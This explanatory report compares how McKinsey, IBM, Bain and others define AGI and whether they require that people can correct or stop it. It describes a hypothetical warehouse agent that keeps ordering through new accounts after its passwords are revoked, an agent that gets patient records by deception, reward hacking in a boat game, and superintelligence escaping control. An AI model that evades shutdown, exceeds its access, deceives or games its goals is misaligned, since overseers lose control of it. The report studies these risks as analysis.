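# How companies outside the frontier AI labs describe AGI and its risks

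## AGI, control and the companies in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. The best-known accounts of both come from frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, and from researchers who study the dangers of such models. People who buy or install AI for a business often read about AGI elsewhere, perhaps in a briefing from a consultancy such as McKinsey or Bain, on the website of a software vendor such as IBM or Salesforce, or in the technical literature of a company that makes industrial machines. Analyst firms such as Gartner and Forrester, which sell research and advice to technology buyers and vendors, also write about it.

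The readers of these texts are executives, engineers and purchasing staff. An executive may reallocate a budget on hearing that AGI is near. An engineer must decide what a machine does when its software misbehaves, and a purchasing officer must decide what a supplier has to prove before the company signs a contract. Analysts know this, and one heading in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* is "Change The Label, Change Your Plans".

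Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when people can announce its arrival. The paper argues that this announcement then moves valuations, hastens or delays regulation, and changes the terms on which firms decide to build, buy or depend on others. It doesn't measure these effects, but one contract supports the argument. Under terms collected by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, or through 2030, whichever came first. The two companies changed their agreement in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm for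 Microsoft's customers. However, that contract was between a frontier lab and one of its biggest backers, so it doesn't show whether a definition on a consultancy's web page has any influence.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are borderline cases because they build AI models and also sell cloud services, software or chips to other businesses. They also have financial ties to the labs. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to Directions on Microsoft, and Amazon has said it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It therefore works better to sort these companies' texts by audience than by company. Amazon Web Services' explanations of AGI for its cloud customers belong with those of IBM and Salesforce, while Amazon's reports on how it trained a model belong with the labs' research.

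### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper on future military technology, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The phrase did not catch on. In about 2001, the AI researcher Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same words to Ben Goertzel as a book title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he did not love the name but thought it better than the alternatives.

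*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition of AGI from a 2007 book. The definition calls for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn new ones. So the word "control" appears early in the history of AGI, but it refers to the machine's control over itself.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to frustration with single-purpose systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone who worked on narrower problems. Mitchell adds that as robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, the meaning of AGI narrowed to what a person can do at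 a computer with an internet connection. For manufacturers whose machines lift, cut and drive, this definition excludes the physical work that poses most of the risk of injury.

### Three reference definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a much-quoted definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures AGI by paid work and treats autonomy as one of its properties. OpenAI also promises in the charter to do research to make AGI safe, and to stop competing with any careful, value-aligned project that comes close to AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter contains nothing about who could interrupt, correct or stop the finished system. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI (Altman, 2026). He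 is chiefly concerned with whether a handful of companies or people at large will hold power over superintelligence, and mentions alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) as work still to do.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid of performance and generality in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of non-physical tasks on which it reaches that standard. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI the 90th and an "Exceptional" AGI the 99th. The paper uses "superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues think "Competent" fits most earlier ideas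 of AGI, and they placed the chatbots of September 2023 one level lower, at "Emerging".

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale with six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible but not mandatory, so a company could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant. AGI is therefore "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy", and they associate the risk of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that people did not intend, with full autonomy. They would also call a system AGI once it has shown it can do the tasks, even if nobody ever deploys it. The part of their definition closest to control is a skill they want any AGI test to include, knowing when to ask a person for help.

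The newest of the three definitions is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which says an AGI at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results, to split cognition into ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10 per cent, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

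None of the ten domains covers whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off. A related sub-skill, under long-term memory, requires a system to retain a user's "rules, preferences, or corrections" and apply them later without a reminder. But a system could pass that test and still resist any correction that got in the way of its aims.

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that hosts the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues on its website, was also behind the 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so indifference cannot explain the gap. The paper addresses control under terms other than AGI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without people. Hendrycks and colleagues note that these types of AI could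 arrive before or after AGI.

Corporate writers are therefore not the only ones who leave control out of the definition of AGI. McKinsey's list for executives and the psychologists' battery are both capability checklists, which define AGI by the abilities a system must show. The ISO/IEC technical standard for AI vocabulary has separate entries for AGI and controllability. Keeping the two apart is reasonable because a system is as able in a sealed test lab as it is outside one. In Google DeepMind's later framework of ten cognitive faculties, Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. They leave tendencies, including alignment with human values, outside their scope but call them critical for decisions about deployment. If the definition required controllability, it would also exclude an AI that matched every human skill but did not respond to its off switch,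 and that is the kind of system people most need a term for.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), a case against building AGI, attributes both the power and the risk of AGI to the combination of high autonomy, high intelligence and high generality. This definition makes the danger clear. But an autonomous machine can still be controlled (a driverless forklift can have a stop button), so even this definition alone leaves open who can stop an AGI.

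A definition of AGI matters much less than what the writer puts after it. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. This definition is as purely about capability as any vendor's, but METR then lists loss of control among the risks, ranging from people passively giving up oversight to systems actively undermining it. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise goes straight from its levels of AGI to the prevention of harm. By contrast, IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an explainer from the engineers' professional society, defines AGI by generality. Its passage on governance points to safety evaluations and a voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but doesn't address whether anybody must be able to stop such a system.

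### Control in one warehouse

"Control" has at least three meanings in this literature, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a distributor puts an AI agent in charge of its warehouse. An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions over many steps, usually with software tools. This one reorders stock, books lorries and directs the robots in the aisles.

Operational control is an organisation's everyday means of governing deployed AI, such as permissions, monitoring, spending limits and shutdown. The warehouse agent may spend up to €5,000 on an order. The distributor's manager approves anything larger, reads the log each morning and can revoke the agent's passwords. If the agent buys forty pallets of printer paper by mistake, the manager cancels the order and lowers the limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's freedom to act as a design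 choice, separate from its ability, and sets out five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The manager is an approver for large orders and an observer for small ones.

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making machines reach or keep a safe state when something fails. A scanner on each robot cuts the power to the wheels when somebody steps into the aisle, and a fault in the scanner also cuts the power. Both happen regardless of what command the agent has sent the robot.

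Safety engineers also use the term "loss of control", but define it differently. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, analyse AI with a method that safety-critical industries have used for decades. It treats a system as safe while it stays within set bounds and as out of control once it leaves them. By that definition, a robot that rolls on for two metres after its scanner has detected a person is a loss of control, even if it then stops. A system may also produce a hazard when each AI component works as its developers trained it to. For example, the agent could send so many robots down one aisle to meet a dispatch target that staff could not get out. Barrett and colleagues do not try to solve alignment with this method, and they leave open whether it would apply to AGI.

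Among AI safety researchers, loss of control usually means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for example because it resists or evades them. In the warehouse example, the manager revokes the agent's passwords and discovers that it has opened other accounts and is still placing orders. The spending limit and the wheel cut-out still work, but the limit applies only to accounts the manager knows about, and the cut-out only stops the wheels.

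Whether that episode is serious enough to count as loss of control depends on the definition. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the runaway agent seems to qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a higher bar. The system must be outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". If the distributor's bank can freeze the payments within hours, the case falls short. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the higher bar to reserve its emergency planning for catastrophes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects further definitions and finds them too diverse to yield a common one.

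According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, the report assessed that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities but not at the level required, and that experts disagreed about how likely such scenarios were. A company that buys an agent has little say over its capabilities or propensities, but can influence its opportunities through the permissions it grants. Operational control is therefore relevant to loss of control, though the two are different.

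Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account, one can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. The distributor might lose control of the agent and still get its parcels out by hand. It might also have working off switches that no one dares to use, because nobody left can run the warehouse without the agent. That would require neither superintelligence nor any resistance from the machine. The definition is very broad, since a firm with a badly kept paper stock ledger could also count as losing control, but it covers a dependence on the agent that a check of the off switch would miss.

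When a vendor promises "human oversight", a buyer cannot tell whether that means approval of large orders, the wheel cut-out, or a way to stop an agent that evades its managers.

### Five questions for every document

A consultant's briefing and a machine-builder's safety guide have little in common on the page. Five questions make them comparable:

1. How does the writer define AGI?
2. When does the writer expect it?
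3. Which risks does the writer name?
4. Must anyone be able to correct or stop the system?
5. What does the writer tell the reader to do or buy?

The fourth question needs a stricter reading than the third because a writer can list loss of control as a risk without requiring anyone to do anything. The fifth question concerns the writer's own interest. Aguilera Briones points out that a criterion is less fit to serve as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, though this doesn't make it false. The reference texts provide a baseline for the answers.

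| Question | OpenAI, charter | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Beats people at most economically valuable work | Performance and generality, against skilled adults | Ten cognitive domains, against a well-educated adult |
| Date | "Uncertain" | No forecast | Full score "unlikely in the next year" (October 2025) |
| Risks | A race without time for precautions; harmful uses; concentration of power | Misuse, job losses and misalignment, at different levels | Pandemic, cyberwarfare and self-sustaining AI, as separate concepts |
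| Correcting or stopping the system | No mention | No requirement; advice to choose the level of autonomy with care | No mention |
| Advice to the reader | None; OpenAI lists its own commitments | Give performance levels in a model's documentation | Report the whole profile of scores, not only the total |

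## McKinsey's list of capabilities for executives

In April 2020, two and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, the consultancy McKinsey published *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* (Berruti, Nel and Whiteman, 2020), a guide for business leaders. It describes AGI as AI that is "as capable of learning intellectual tasks as humans are" and lists seven capabilities AGI would have to master: sensory perception, fine motor skills, natural language understanding, problem solving, navigation, creativity, and social and emotional engagement.

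The definition and the list don't quite match. The list includes picking things up and moving around, which are not intellectual tasks, so a system without a body could meet the definition without having every capability on the list.

Most of the entries describe something people do easily and machines can't. People can easily take a set of keys out of a pocket, for example, but few would let a robot hand do it for them. A home robot should notice that a light bulb has blown and either replace it or notify a repair person, but Berruti and colleagues knew of no system with the common sense to do this.

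For measuring progress, they borrow four tests from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot. Each test compares the machine with a child:

- A two-year-old who has only ever sat on white chairs realises that a black chair, a stool or a stack of books will also do.
- A four-year-old follows a conversation over several turns and understands lying and humour.
- A six-year-old can get dressed and can handle animals and younger siblings.
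- An eight-year-old has beliefs, desires and intentions, can explain them, and can infer other people's.

A machine that passed the fourth test would have aims of its own. Berruti and colleagues count that as progress but don't discuss what a company should do if the machine's aims conflict with the company's.

### Where risk appears in the primer

The primer opens with warnings from well-known technologists and scientists that AGI would put civilisation "under serious threat". Berruti and colleagues respond with forecasts of when AGI might arrive. Brooks expected it in 2300, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis had said it was nowhere close. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thought it could come sooner, giving a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never arrive. Berruti and colleagues conclude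 that even a small chance of AGI within ten years justifies paying attention.

A distant threat can still be serious, so long timelines don't refute the warning. They were a respectable view in 2020 but are less plausible now. Hinton has since reversed that view, and Hassabis said in 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, according to *AI interview*, a collection of quotations from AI leaders.

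Self-improving AI comes up in two places. The entry on creativity mentions "commenters fearing superintelligence", who expect a human-level AI to improve itself rapidly until it far exceeds any person. Berruti and colleagues respond that the AI would have to understand and rewrite a vast amount of code that people had "cobbled together", and that machines were not creative enough to do this. They don't ask whether anyone could stop the process if machines became creative enough. A history sidebar, which McKinsey left out of the web version, describes AI systems that design more capable successors, without mentioning any danger.

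The primer ends with seven actions for executives:

1. Follow AGI developments and connect with start-ups.
2. Simplify processes and digitise data so that existing AI can use them.
3. Invest in "human in the loop" tools that augment people's intelligence.
4. Let staff outside the IT department build technology.
5. Organise workers so that they can move easily between projects.
6. Place small bets, for example on companies doing ambitious AI research.
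7. Work on open innovation with other companies, governments and universities.

The sixth action uses "existential risks" to mean risks to the reader's business. A company that took this action would hedge against AGI by funding the firms trying to build it. That might protect its shareholders, but it would do nothing about the threat to civilisation mentioned in the first paragraph.

The primer includes some advice on control. Berruti and colleagues say that executives should begin to consider the right "governance, conditions, and boundaries for success", and that giving more staff the power to build technology "does not mean letting technology run wild". But this governance is meant to help the business succeed and to encourage innovation. The examples of keeping a human in the loop are analytics software and digital assistants for call-centre staff, and the stated benefit is productivity.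 A call-centre worker could presumably overrule such an assistant, but the primer doesn't require this.

### The 2024 explainer

McKinsey rewrote the guide after ChatGPT's release. The new version, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024), lists eight capabilities instead of seven because it splits sensory perception into visual and audio perception. It keeps the other six and many of the examples.

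Several smaller changes in the 2024 explainer make AGI look more remote and less dangerous. Its opening no longer includes the warnings about civilisation. The 2020 primer attributed the view that AGI was decades away to "many of the most respected researchers and academics"; the explainer attributes it to "most researchers and academics", although the only work on AGI in its reference list is the primer. The explainer keeps Brooks's forecast of 2300 but omits Sutton's estimate of a 25 per cent chance by 2030. Its entry on creativity no longer mentions the people who feared superintelligence, and now attributes the idea of AI exceeding human intelligence to "sci-fi fantasies".

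The clearest physical hazard in McKinsey's list is a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign because somebody has stuck tape on it. The danger comes from the car's poor vision. Nothing in the list suggests that a machine with all eight capabilities could also be dangerous.

McKinsey's advice to executives includes a point on ethics and security that covers cybersecurity, data privacy and algorithmic bias. These are real problems with AI that companies already use, but none of them concerns an AI system that people can't correct. McKinsey also advises executives to invest in AI now, warns them about "the cost of doing nothing", and invites readers three times on the same page to learn more about QuantumBlack, its own AI business.

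McKinsey doesn't appear to have revised this position. In June 2026 it still wrote in its index of explainers that many researchers thought AGI was "decades, if not centuries" away. Three months later, Nvidia's chief executive announced that AGI had arrived and OpenAI's president described the start of an AGI era, though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. *AGI timeline*, from the rival consultancy BCG, instead tells chief executives that AI leaders disagree about whether AGI is near.

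### The list against the AI of late 2026

| Capability | What was missing, according to the 2020 primer | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory perception | Judging depth from a still image; recognising a taped stop sign | Mostly met |
| Fine motor skills | Taking keys from a pocket | Not met reliably |
| Language understanding | Following context over several sentences | Met |
| Problem solving | Diagnosing and fixing everyday faults | Met for well-defined problems, uneven elsewhere |
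| Navigation | Moving through new places without human preparation | Partly met; driverless taxis run in mapped areas |
| Creativity | Understanding and improving code that people wrote | Met |
| Social and emotional engagement | Being good company; empathy | People seek out chatbots; empathy is disputed |

Progress in problem solving has been the most uneven. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office processes. The 2020 example was changing a light bulb, and a robot that can find the ladder and change the bulb is still harder to build than a system that solves very hard mathematics problems. Humanoid robots are already working in warehouses and on shop floors, as a December 2025 episode of McKinsey's *At the Edge*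 podcast discusses.

An executive who followed the checklist would have learned a good deal from these results about which jobs and products AI might change. But the checklist would have been a poor guide to loss of control, which also depends on a system's propensities and opportunities. It covers only capabilities, and many of those are irrelevant to evading control. The runaway warehouse agent, for example, did not need fine motor skills, so robots' trouble with pockets would be no reason to put off worrying about such an agent.

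The creativity entry bears most directly on control, and the checklist is least helpful there. The reader can tick the box once AI can improve human-written code, which is the point where the difficult questions start for people at the frontier labs. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, counts recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI, which then improves it further) among four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and treats the step beyond AGI as a matter for research and governance. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Wang offers a judgement rather than evidence, but the word "unconstrained" makes the danger depend on what limits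 people set, and a tick next to "creativity" doesn't record those limits.

The primer's list, like the researchers' definitions, can reasonably leave out control. The advice that follows the list also leaves it out, which is harder to defend because that was the natural place to discuss it.

### McKinsey's advice on AI agents

McKinsey has since written about control in much more detail, but in its work on AI agents. *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, which the firm reprinted in a November 2025 collection on risk, doesn't use the term AGI. It calls agents "digital insiders" that can cause harm unintentionally, through poor alignment, or deliberately, if an attacker compromises them. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent obtains patient records by pretending that a doctor asked for them.

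The playbook tells companies to prepare a contingency plan for every critical agent. They should first simulate the worst cases, including agents that stop responding, depart from their objective or act maliciously. They should then make sure they can terminate the agent and have a fallback. Finally, they should run it in a closed environment with defined access to networks and data, so they can isolate it immediately.

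This is operational control, and it answers the fourth of the five questions far better than either AGI guide. It would also help with the runaway warehouse agent, because an agent without access to the open internet can't open accounts with new suppliers. But the playbook doesn't cover an agent capable enough to break out of its closed environment, so it still falls short of a plan for AGI.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations and found that only about 30 per cent had reached the third of four maturity levels in governing and controlling agents. McKinsey designed the scale and sells help with moving up it. The playbook cites a finding that 80 per cent of organisations have seen risky behaviour from agents, while about 8 per cent in the survey reported an AI incident. These figures are hard to reconcile, though the two questions presumably set very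 different thresholds.

Other recent McKinsey texts go further than the explainer on both ability and risk. *The big rethink* says that judgement, problem solving and "even creativity" are within reach of AI, and predicts that the limiting factor will be people's "ability to oversee and manage agents". It calls the questions agents raise existential for both society and companies, though those it lists are mostly about talent, competition and organisation. On a McKinsey podcast, the partner Rich Isenberg describes giving software agency as "a transfer of decision rights" and asks who is accountable when the system acts.

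McKinsey's economists have also described very wide automation that does not depend on AGI. In *Agents, robots, and us*, a study of work that people share with agents and robots, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate that existing technology could in theory automate more than half of US work hours. They stress that this is not a forecast of job losses, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). An executive who looks up "AGI" on McKinsey's website reads that it is decades away and that the risks to consider are bias, privacy and cybersecurity. The advice on shutting down a misbehaving agent is in a separate article, which readers would find under a different search term.

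### How the list spread

Parts of both guides appear on other companies' websites. The clearest case of copying is *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a page by the software vendor Bestarion. It has McKinsey's eight capabilities in the same order and keeps the instruction "Click each card to learn more", although the cards are now a plain numbered list. It also reproduces McKinsey's list of six reference articles, including the authors and dates. ABN Asia's *What is needed for AI to become AGI?* turns the eight cards into slides and keeps much of the wording, including the line about trusting robots to operate on our loved ones.

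*What is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, from the trade publication EdgeIR, repeats Brooks's forecast of 2300 and credits McKinsey for it. By then the forecast had passed from Brooks to the primer, and from there to the explainer and the trade press, and no one along the way had checked it against newer forecasts.

The evidence for two other pages is strong but circumstantial. The technology site TechTarget illustrates AGI with taking keys from a pocket, recognising colour, perceiving depth in static images and improving human-written code. All four examples appear in the 2020 primer, and TechTarget is unlikely to have chosen them independently. *What is artificial general intelligence?* (Boyington, 2025), written for the online-course provider edX, uses two of McKinsey's headings word for word: "What is needed for AI to become AGI?" and "What can executives do about AGI?". The list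 of abilities under the first is similar but shorter, and the answer to the second directs readers to edX's courses. Common phrasing is a less likely explanation for two identical headings than for one.

The description of self-improvement changed most as the list spread. The 2020 version described it as something people feared, and the 2024 version as a sci-fi fantasy. Bestarion made it a requirement, saying AGI "should exhibit creativity", including the ability to rewrite its own code. TechTarget gives improving human-written code as an example of what AGI could do, without mentioning that this was once part of a warning. Boyington's version defines creativity as making up original stories and ideas, and omits self-improvement.

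## The "What is AGI?" pages of IBM, Bain, AWS and smaller vendors

Bestarion and edX used McKinsey's material in a kind of web page that many technology vendors publish. The title is a question people type into search engines, such as "What is artificial general intelligence?". The first sentences give a definition short enough for a search engine to display on its own. Sections on history, types, challenges and frequently asked questions follow, and the page usually ends with an offer of software or advice. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, keeps its AGI page in a library of "cloud computing concepts". The analytics firm LatentView keeps its page in a glossary, near entries on pricing analytics and market basket analysis.

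The software company Databricks spells out "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" more than a dozen times in *What is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a sign of writing for search engines. Still, a purchasing officer who sees the term in a supplier's brochure may read one of these pages and nothing else about AGI.

### IBM's eight families of definition

Bergmann and Downie (2024) wrote the most scholarly of these pages for IBM, which last updated it on 14 July 2026. It has the same title as McKinsey's explainer, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, but a very different approach. Bergmann and Downie define AGI as a hypothetical stage of machine learning at which a system can "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". They then go through eight families of definition, drawing on the Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, and find fault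 with nearly all of them:

1. The Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a person in writing. It often shows only how easy people are to fool, as the simple chatbot ELIZA did in 1966.
2. "Strong AI" requires consciousness. Philosophers don't agree on what understanding is, and human-level performance may not need it.
3. Some researchers want to imitate the brain. Many of the most capable models don't strictly do so.
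4. Others ask for human-level performance on cognitive tasks, without settling which tasks or which people.
5. Another family stresses the ability to learn new tasks. Bergmann and Downie object that a language model can't also learn to drive a car.
6. OpenAI's charter measures economically valuable work, which leaves out abilities whose price is hard to set, such as artistic creativity.
7. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus looks for flexible, general and reliable intelligence. His five proposed tests include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but these may not cover all of intelligence.
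8. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, proposed "artificial capable intelligence". His test is to turn $100,000 into $1 million, which Bergmann and Downie consider too narrow.

The page mentions alignment only once, when Bergmann and Downie criticize Suleyman's test by saying that "focusing solely on profit introduces significant alignment risks". They are right, since an AI whose only aim is to multiply its money might cheat customers to do it. They don't explain the risks themselves, though a footnote cites a research paper on the subject, and the page has no section on the risks of AGI.

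Bergmann and Downie come close to the subject once more when they discuss OpenAI's definition. They ask whether an AI really outperforms people at a job if legal, ethical or social reasons prevent anyone from deploying it. Someone would have to decide to hold the system back, but they consider only how this affects the definition. They also repeatedly use the paper by Morris and colleagues, but leave out the link it draws between full autonomy and misalignment.

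The page gives two answers to the question of whether AGI already exists. The main text reports a dispute in which the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models had reached AGI because they were so general, and Morris and colleagues replied that generality without good performance wasn't enough. The FAQ simply answers "No". The evidence is old for a page updated in 2026. Its example of a language model's limits is GPT-4, and its newest forecast comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

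Another of the seven questions is whether AI agents are the same as AGI. Bergmann and Downie answer that agents typically work within defined domains. Below the questions, IBM offers watsonx Orchestrate, its software for building agents. The distinction between agents and AGI is accurate, but it may reassure a buyer too much. The runaway warehouse agent was far from AGI, but it kept ordering after the manager had revoked its passwords.

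### What IBM publishes on superintelligence and alignment

IBM discusses control at length on pages about terms other than AGI. In an explainer on artificial superintelligence, Mucci and Stryker (2023) warn that such a system "could surpass human control", manipulate other systems and take over advanced weapons. They call international regulations and safeguards crucial.

Jonker and Gomstyn (2024), in *What is AI alignment?*, list controllability as one of four principles of alignment, along with robustness, interpretability and ethicality. They define a controllable system as one that responds to human intervention. They also describe an OpenAI experiment in which an AI agent learned to score points in a boat-racing game by repeatedly hitting the same targets in a lagoon, without winning the race. The agent pursued the goal its developers wrote down instead of the one they meant, in this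 case harmlessly. Their catastrophic example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that converts the Earth into paperclip factories. They add that existential risk from AI "first requires artificial general intelligence (AGI) to become a reality". If so, IBM's page on AGI is an obvious place to mention the risk.

*What is superalignment?*, Jonker and McGrath's explainer on how people might supervise and govern superintelligence, addresses the risks of AGI most directly. They write that systems including AGI could be "exponentially riskier" and harder to control than current AI, and they list loss of control first among five risks. They report that most experts consider a takeover by humanoid robots unlikely, but warn that an AGI that drifted from its goals could be catastrophic in critical infrastructure or national defence. They say current alignment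 techniques are probably inadequate for systems smarter than people, because the techniques depend on human judgement.

Jonker and McGrath describe three possible remedies:

- In scalable oversight, people use AI to help them supervise other AI. Anthropic tested a version in which people answered questions with a language model's help, and they scored better than either the model or people alone.
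- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model trains a stronger one. OpenAI had a model at about the level of GPT-2 train one at the level of GPT-4, and the result performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.
- In automated alignment research, AI systems that people have already aligned look for new methods, and people review their work.

The two experiments measured how well people or models performed tasks, not whether a capable system would accept correction or shutdown. The page ends by offering watsonx.governance, IBM's software for managing and monitoring AI. A buyer could use it for operational control of current systems, but Jonker and McGrath themselves say there is no established method for aligning AGI.

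IBM's *AI superintelligence*, another article on the same website, is much more sceptical. In it, Brent Smolinski, an IBM vice president, calls talk of imminent superintelligence "totally exaggerated". He thinks AI lacks something fundamental, because language models need the whole internet to learn conversation, far more than a person needs. He worries that "fearmongering" will lead to regulation that protects established companies from newcomers. The article also quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks it may be virtually impossible for people to control an AI that surpasses them, and that bias and unemployment are trivial by comparison. IBM's website therefore carries both a call for international safeguards and a complaint about calls for regulation.

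### From Watson to "AI orchestration"

IBM used to steer away from the language of AGI. In the 2010s it marketed Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as "cognitive computing", and it preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". With both phrases, IBM presented the software as an aid to a person who remains in charge.

*Getting ready for artificial general intelligence with examples*, an undated page by Mucci and Stryker with spending figures from 2023 and 2024, describes machines with "human-like autonomy", but a person usually makes the decision in its examples. An AGI drafts code and the programmer reviews it. An AGI spots a likely fall in the market and the fund manager adjusts the portfolio. Mucci and Stryker say human oversight would "remain crucial for final decision-making" in finance, but they don't say this about other industries. Their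 AGI-driven car picks its own route and only informs the passengers.

The same page lists seven skills that AGI would have to master. The list matches the eight skills in McKinsey's 2024 explainer, in the same order, except that it omits language understanding. Mucci and Stryker recommend preparing for AGI with good data infrastructure, a team of specialists and IBM's watsonx products.

In December 2025 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave current technology a "0-1%" chance of reaching AGI, according to Business Today's *‘$1.5 trillion bets’: IBM CEO sounds alarm on AI spending* (2025). He objected to the race for AGI on economic grounds. Fortune (2025) reported his view that there was "no way" the big technology companies' investments in data centres made sense. According to Williams in *IBM’s Krishna*, filling a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $80 billion, so the 100 gigawatts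 that companies have announced would cost about $8 trillion, and the owners would need some $800 billion in profit each year just to service that capital.

By mid-2026, Krishna had stopped mentioning AGI when he described IBM's strategy. He never uses the term in *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, an interview with Masters of Scale. He says IBM is not a provider of foundation models (the large general models on which other AI products run) and expects them to become commodities. He describes IBM's role as helping customers use each model economically and safely, including smaller ones that cost about a hundredth as much to run.

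In that interview, Krishna does discuss everyday operational control. One model does the work and a second checks it, and a system that is unsure of an answer should pass the case to a person. He also admits that IBM made strategic mistakes with Watson, above all by starting with healthcare, an industry it didn't know. In October 2026, he told financial analysts that the advantage would go to a company that could operate AI "securely, efficiently and sustainably" (Kovar, 2026, *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*).

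This scepticism suits IBM's business, because a customer who believes the largest models are about to become AGI has less reason to buy IBM's small models and its software for switching between suppliers. Krishna may be sincere, and his estimate covers only current technology, so it doesn't rule out AGI by another route. But the estimate would give IBM a reason to treat the control of AGI as a distant problem.

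### Bain's warning and Bain's advice

*What is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, by the consultancy Bain, lists "existential risk and control" as its first concern, followed by job losses, accountability and military use. Bain warns that an advanced AGI could develop goals that conflict with human interests, "even subtly", with irreversible results. It says people "must be able to restrain or deactivate it", but that restrictive programming and other controls "can be ineffective against a sufficiently intelligent model".

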